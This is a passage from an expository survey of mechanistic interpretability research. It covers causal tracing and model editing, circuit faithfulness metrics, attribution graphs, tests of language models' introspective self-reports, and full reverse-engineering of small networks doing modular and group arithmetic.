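| Remove $B$ | 3 | 3 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $A$ but hold $B$ at its normal value | 3 | 0 |

Removing one path at a time has no effect in either network, so a researcher may conclude that both paths are irrelevant. Removing both shows that this is wrong but doesn't distinguish the two networks. The last experiment does, because it stops the backup from responding. Path patching and measures of direct effect use the same idea.

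In the second network, "would the answer have changed without $A$?" and "did $A$ produce the answer?" therefore have different answers. The total effect is a correct answer to the first question but not to the second. To claim that a component plays no part, researchers need evidence from at least a few joint removals, or from measuring how other components respond.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

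The same difference between questions caused long-running confusion in research on how models recall facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, which uses three runs of a model to find where it recalls a fact.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes much less probable.
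3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one position and layer, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, had a strong effect. The researchers then wrote new facts into such layers with a method called ROME. It changes the MLP's output weights from $W$ to

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top},$$

which adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the MLP's output for activations $x$. The vector $b$ picks out the subject, and $a$ pushes the model towards the new answer, for example "Rome". The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the traced layers store the facts.

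Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit at the traced location does not show whether editing works better where tracing gives a stronger result, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether that is the best place for it. They added the missing control by editing other layers too, and found that the tracing result barely predicted which layers were good places to edit. Edits also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored.

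The formula shows how this can happen. An edit needs activations that identify the subject, so that $b \cdot x$ is large for the Eiffel Tower and small for other things, and an output direction that favours "Rome". It doesn't need the fact "Paris" to be in $W$. Makelov and colleagues connected this with their dormant directions. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that was disconnected in the original model, the edits almost completely failed, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success.

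This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the answer, because an edit is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the original answer in the part that was edited.

The result refutes the practical advice to trace a fact first and edit wherever the trace is strongest. It also means that the edits don't independently support the location found by causal tracing. It doesn't show that the tracing measurements were wrong. Tracing identifies which normal activations can restore an answer after the input is damaged, and these needn't be in the same place as the weights that an edit can change to produce a new answer.

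But the tracing result also does not show that the fact is stored in the restored layer. Restoring a layer might bring "Paris" back because the layer passes on the subject's identity, which later layers need to look up the city. And if several layers contribute to the same fact, restoring one at a time may miss some of them. Another control is to ask the model related questions after the edit. Makelov and colleagues report other researchers' finding that changing one fact often fails to change facts that follow from it. We would expect this if many edits add a new response to a subject without replacing the knowledge that the model uses elsewhere.

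### Circuit scores depend on how researchers remove the rest

To score a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate (remove) everything outside it, for example by replacing each component's output with zero, its average over some set of texts, or its value on another text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method strongly affect the score. They conclude that the score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the type of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

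In an invented model, head $A$ outputs 1.5 in favour of the right name, and head $B$ outputs 2 if the next word should be a name and 0 otherwise. The right name's lead over the wrong one is $A \times B$, which is normally 3. A researcher claims that $A$ alone is the circuit and removes $B$ in one of three ways.

| Replacement for $B$ | Value of $B$ | Right name's lead | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
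| Average over sentences that all end before a name | 2 | 3 | 100% |
| Average over ordinary text, where a name comes next 5% of the time | 0.1 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All three scores are correct. The first measures whether $A$ can choose between two names when the rest of the model already supplies the information that a name comes next. The other two also require the circuit to supply that information, which $A$ can't do. The 87% score for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit came from the first kind of test, with averages over sentences from the same template, so it measures how well the circuit chooses the name, not how well it completes the sentence from scratch.

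The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose a model favours the right name by a logit difference of 3 in each of two sentences, while the circuit's differences are 7 and −1. Both average 3, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by average logit difference, but it gets one of the two answers wrong. Counting right answers would reveal this, but it hides changes too small to flip an answer, as in the dispute over GPT-2's MLP.

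Benchmarks can make scores comparable by having everyone use the same procedure, but that procedure still defines the task. Miller and colleagues released software for running many types of ablation, which makes it practical to compare their scores for the same circuit. Differences between the scores can be informative. In the invented model, a researcher can tell from the fall from 100% to 5% that something outside the circuit supplies the information that a name comes next, and so where to look for the missing part.

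## Single-case studies: tracing one answer and checking the model's own account

The faithfulness scores for GPT-2's circuit are averages over many sentences, but people who ask why a model gave an answer usually mean one particular answer. That is a counterfactual question, on the third rung of Pearl's ladder. An average effect isn't enough to answer it, so researchers have to intervene on the run that produced the answer.

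Two ways to investigate a single answer are to trace the computation that produced it and to ask the model how it got there. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried both on the sum 36 + 59 and got different accounts.

### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one next word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Their method has six steps.

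1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing the activations it reads, it reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

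where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature that reads from layer 3 can therefore contribute to the MLP output of layer 3 and of every later layer.

2. Put the features in place of the MLPs. This gives the *replacement model*.
3. Adapt the replacement model to the prompt. The researchers add an *error term* wherever the predicted MLP output differs from the real one, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run.
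4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is a plain sum. A source $s$ contributes $a_s\,w_{s\to t}$ to a target $t$, where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If three sources contribute 2.0, 0.7 and −0.4, the target's input is 2.3.
5. Prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.
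6. Inhibit or boost these groups in the *original* model and compare the effects with the graph.

After step 2, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only about 50% of test prompts. After step 3, the replacement matches the original exactly on the prompt under study, but the error terms force this match, so it isn't evidence for the graph. The two models could still respond differently to a change, so most of the evidence has to come from step 6.

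*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) illustrates that step with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer on this prompt depended on a representation of the state, because a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" wouldn't lead to Sacramento.

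### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured any effects, which protects against fitting the explanation to the results. The tests are lenient in other ways. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects. They tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions. Some agreement with the graph is automatic because the procedure holds activations before a chosen layer at values derived from the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

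More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original had shifted in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

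The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out a loop shown in the other graph, where Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model has this loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful to the model.

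Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe the examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

The method fails in some predictable ways. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model chose B. The graph traced this to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The model presumably selected the option through attention, which the method takes as given. In another case, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term.

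A graph can also miss the effect of a feature being *inactive*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, we need to know why its "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph shows only active features.

### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One path estimates the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

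The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so if $f(x,y)$ is the input it receives for the numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

For a feature to detect "the sum is 5", both terms on the left would have to exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right would then exceed it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step from the two numbers can therefore detect particular combinations, but not sums in general.

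Interventions mostly supported the two paths. Suppressing the features for a last digit disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact, while suppressing the approximate features did the reverse. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change better than it predicted the new digit. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model answer 98, as if both last digits were 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features made it answer 91, although two last digits of 6 would give 92.

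Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 and 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Tests like this matter for a single-case study because they show that part of the explanation also holds for a very different input.

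The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method schools teach, but the graph showed a different one. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording of the question hadn't made the model switch methods.

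The graph is incomplete, so its error terms might hide some carrying. Even if they do, the model's reply leaves out the size estimate, which the interventions showed to matter. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, which it could imitate without access to how it adds.

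The model's reply is therefore a second piece of behaviour with its own causes, which a researcher could trace in another attribution graph. The reply is evidence about the first computation only if it depends on that computation, so that the model would have described a different route if it had used one to reach 95. But a model that has learned the textbook explanation would probably mention carrying whichever route it used.

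### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested whether any self-reports depend on internal states in this way. He set four conditions for a report to demonstrate introspection:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only be repeating its training.
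- The influence must be internal, so that the model can't infer the state from text it has already written.
- The model must represent the fact *that* it is in the state before reporting it. If extra activity simply makes "love" the likeliest word after "I am thinking about", the report fails this condition.

Lindsey created a known internal state by recording a model's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracting its activations on a control text, and adding the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation. The prompt in that conversation explained that someone might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before anything it had written could have revealed the concept.

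Lindsey found that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the best layer and strength. The commercial models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. So these reports sometimes depend on the injected state. Lindsey warns that the rest of a report may still be invented, for example when a model adds that the thought felt unusually intense.

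Another experiment tested a model's reports about its intentions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's previous reply, where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model normally called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The answer therefore depended on the earlier activations, as the second condition requires. But it was wrong, because the experimenter had chosen the word, so a model's answer can depend on its internal state without being a true account of what happened.

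In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) propose a more modest reading of the injection results. They repeated the experiment extensively in large open-source models and found that the models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer words of output to report an injection than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. This suggests that detection and identification are separate processes, and that identification is slower.

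Lindsey partly anticipates this reading. He admits he has no direct evidence for the fourth condition, and accepts that a model may recognise only that a thought is unusual for its context. The two papers also studied different models, so poor identification in the open-source models doesn't invalidate the correct answers from Opus. But if detection doesn't depend on content, then "I notice an injected thought" is better evidence than what the model then says about that thought.

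The ability also depends heavily on training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues again found moderate detection rates without false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had learned to be in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. They conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) induced part of it by training a model with 7 billion parameters to report injected concepts. The model then correctly named concepts that weren't in that training, such as "volcano". This skill may be real even though it was trained, but it consists of recognising a disturbance that researchers added, which gives little reason to expect that the same model could describe how it adds two numbers.

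### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that reports draw on when nobody has injected anything. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

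$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$. The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying by the model's output matrix then gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. They call activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, the *J-space*.

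Unlike an attribution graph, the lens is the same for every prompt, so its reading of a particular run is a guess based on average effects. The researchers tested these guesses by swapping concepts within the run. For two words with directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, they measured how strongly each was present and exchanged the two values. If the strengths are 5 and 1, the swap adds $-4v_s + 4v_t$ to the activations and changes nothing else.

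Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might already partly encode the answer "6", in which case the swap wouldn't show that the model used the hidden step. As evidence against this, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the hidden step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers. They also obtained representations of the concepts without the lens, split each one into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped the parts separately. The first column of figures below is for prompts that ask the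 model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The second is for 90 questions with a hidden step.

| What the swap exchanged | New item among the top five reports | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the representations' variance in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some link with reports is built in. The results for hidden steps are more surprising, since the model never says "spider". The directions also came from unrelated texts, which makes them harder to dismiss as parasites than a map fitted to the task.

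### When the report and the task use different states

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same for all eight passages they tried.

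A similar split appeared when the model had to break lines at a consistent width. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, and changing the numbers there did not affect where it broke the lines. When the model was asked for the length of the line, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently had the length in both cases but used a different representation of it for each task.

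These cases suggest how a self-report can be sincere, in the limited sense that it matches the state the model reports from, and still misdescribe the process that produced the answer. They may also help explain the reply about carrying. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in that order. A report that drew on these states could list the intermediate results correctly, but the states contain no information about how the model got 21 from 4 and 17.

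Reasoning that a model writes out *before* its answer is different, because the model takes it as input when working out the rest. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on maths word problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. They suggest that the written steps substituted for the suppressed internal states.

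The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether models have experiences. They acknowledge that transformers lack the recurrent loops the theory describes in brains. They also leave open whether the J-space represents the model's own states or just holds ordinary information in an easily accessible form, so Lindsey's fourth condition remains unsettled here too. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary isn't a fully independent check, because the Anthropic report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

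The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry, and some of its readouts make no sense to the researchers. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, which could be because there is little to find or because the lens misses it. In a test of whether one swap works for different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them inside the J-space along directions that don't match the words for them.

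## Complete analysis of small networks

Attribution graphs leave much of a large model's computation unexplained. A very small network that does one precisely defined task is easier to explain fully, because researchers can examine all of its weights and test it on every possible input. The best-known example does a kind of addition, and the explanation of how it works is probably the clearest so far to connect a network's weights, activations and behaviour.

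### Adding on a circle

*Modular addition* is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number $P$. Clocks use it with $P = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do it with $P = 113$, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

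According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where the whole number $k$ is a *frequency*.

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. Write $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles. The attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of their sum:

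$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin(w_k c).$$

4. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies and chooses the highest total.

It needs no separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

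We can check this by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer should be 2. With $k = 1$, each step is a seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The identities give

$$\cos(9w_1) = 0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223, \qquad \sin(9w_1) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975.$$

These are also the cosine and sine for 2. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

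| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every frequency gives 2 the highest score, but the runner-up varies by frequency, so adding the scores widens the gap between 2 and the other answers. This matters much more with $P = 113$, where a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

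### Weights, activations and ablations

Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of a constant and sines and cosines at up to 56 frequencies, so finding sines and cosines in a network proves nothing by itself. The evidence is that this network uses few of those frequencies. Its embedding weights were of significant size at only six, and later parts of the network used five of the six. Only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, were needed to reproduce the weights that connect the 512 MLP neurons to the output, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

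The account also predicts the MLP's activations along each of the ten directions. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, for example, they should be a multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$. The predicted functions explained 93–98% of the variance along these directions. Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

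Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the *loss*, the average penalty for giving the right answer too little probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
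| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |

The network does slightly better when researchers remove everything the explanation leaves out. By comparison, the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects did somewhat worse than the whole model and relied on MLPs that nobody had explained.

The explanation also helped show when the network learned the algorithm, which someone looking only at behaviour would have dated thousands of passes too late. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and tested them on the training sums with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes and built the circular algorithm between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its accuracy on new sums was still poor. That accuracy jumped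 only when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many networks learn modular addition without adding angles. They called the angle-adding algorithm above the *Clock* and compared two kinds of one-layer transformer with $P = 59$. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight whatever they were. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the network with ordinary attention used the Clock.

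The other network used an algorithm called the *Pizza*, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). For 1 and 1, it is the point for 1 itself, (0.62, 0.78). These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, but the midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 modulo 7 lie on the same line through it. The network can therefore find the answer from the line alone. To ignore which side the midpoint is on, it needs absolute values, which a ReLU layer computes easily because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do.

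The two algorithms give candidate $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It affects the winning answer's margin, but not which answer wins. The score for the right answer, with $k = 1$ and $P = 7$, shows the difference.

| Sum (all equal 2 modulo 7) | Clock | Pizza |
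|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The Pizza algorithm is unreliable when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the network with ordinary attention got 100%.

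When the constant-attention network had only one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula could easily have taken the 75% as support for it and attributed the rest to noise.

Next, they trained networks with different mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza, and those above a fairly sharp threshold learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison got every validation sum right, so their accuracy was the same whichever algorithm they learned.

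These two algorithms cover only part of what networks learn. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, using algorithms that Zhong and colleagues left for future work. These results don't refute the account of the original network, which has ordinary attention, but they show that a complete explanation of one network doesn't necessarily apply to another that does the same task equally well.

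### Two explanations of the same weights

In the Clock and Pizza case, different networks had learned different algorithms. In another dispute, two groups studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about what it was doing.

The task generalises modular addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a *group* called $S_5$, and doing any two of them in a row has the same effect as a single one. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one with the same effect. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains that the test pairs contain only rearrangements seen in training, but in new combinations, so the network has to learn the rule for combining them.

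Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. For any group, one can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

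They had good evidence for this. In one network, the predicted scores for just two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general algorithm but not the details.

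Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, each neuron checks one fact about the combined rearrangement. For example, a neuron might check whether it moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves that object to place $j$, and the next one fills place 1 with the object from place $i$. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when $i = j$. The neuron receives

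- 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for $i$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and
- −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for $j$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The two numbers cancel exactly when $i = j$. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell a match from a negative sum. There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the rearrangement. The rearrangements that share one such fact form a *coset*, which gives the account its name.

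Stander and colleagues tested this by changing 128 trained networks. If only cancellation matters, reversing the signs of both inputs to the hidden layer shouldn't affect accuracy, but reversing only one should ruin it. Accuracy was 100% after reversing both and 0% after reversing either one alone. They also replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, which responds equally to positive and negative sums. This reduced the loss from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that, although most changes to a trained network's arithmetic would damage it. The coset account predicts this improvement, but according to Stander and colleagues, the matrix account doesn't.

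They argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account too. For example, if the network counts how many cosets two rearrangements share, its scores will correlate with the matrix formula even though it never multiplies matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that explains why both accounts seemed right. The 4 × 4 matrices for $S_5$ act on a set of five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix only swaps these vectors around. A neuron's response to its left input $x$ has the form

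$$b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a ,$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is fixed. This is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$, so a search for matrices will find them. But $\rho(x)^{\top}b$ is always one of the same five vectors, so the response can take at most five values, and a search for cosets will find those. In the example above, the values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each group had found a real pattern in the weights, and both had supported their accounts with ablations.

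### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method is based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input.

A *compact proof* relies on a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number that can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The program uses the explanation to skip computation, but it must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The program's running time measures the proof's length.

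Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small attention-only transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. They attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, then copy what they attend to. Because attention mixes the copied numbers in proportion to their attention weights, the researchers can prove that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on inputs that combine them.

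| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group together all numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. To cut the computation by another factor of 16, the researchers had to use more of their explanation, and the guarantee fell to 70%. The shorter proofs assume the explanation is more exact than it is, for example that attention depends only on the size of the number. The guarantee depends partly on how faithful the explanation is. Even when the proofs had the same length, it tended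 to be better for networks in which the assumption about attention was closer to the truth.

But the last two rows use the same explanation of the same networks, so the guarantee also depends on how cleverly the researchers write the proof. Small errors can weaken the guarantee too. In these transformers, attention depends on a product of several matrices, each slightly different from its simplified version. The differences mostly don't add up in practice, but a proof that can't show this has to assume that they do. For one shortcut, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a correct explanation of a large network may not lead to a useful guarantee.

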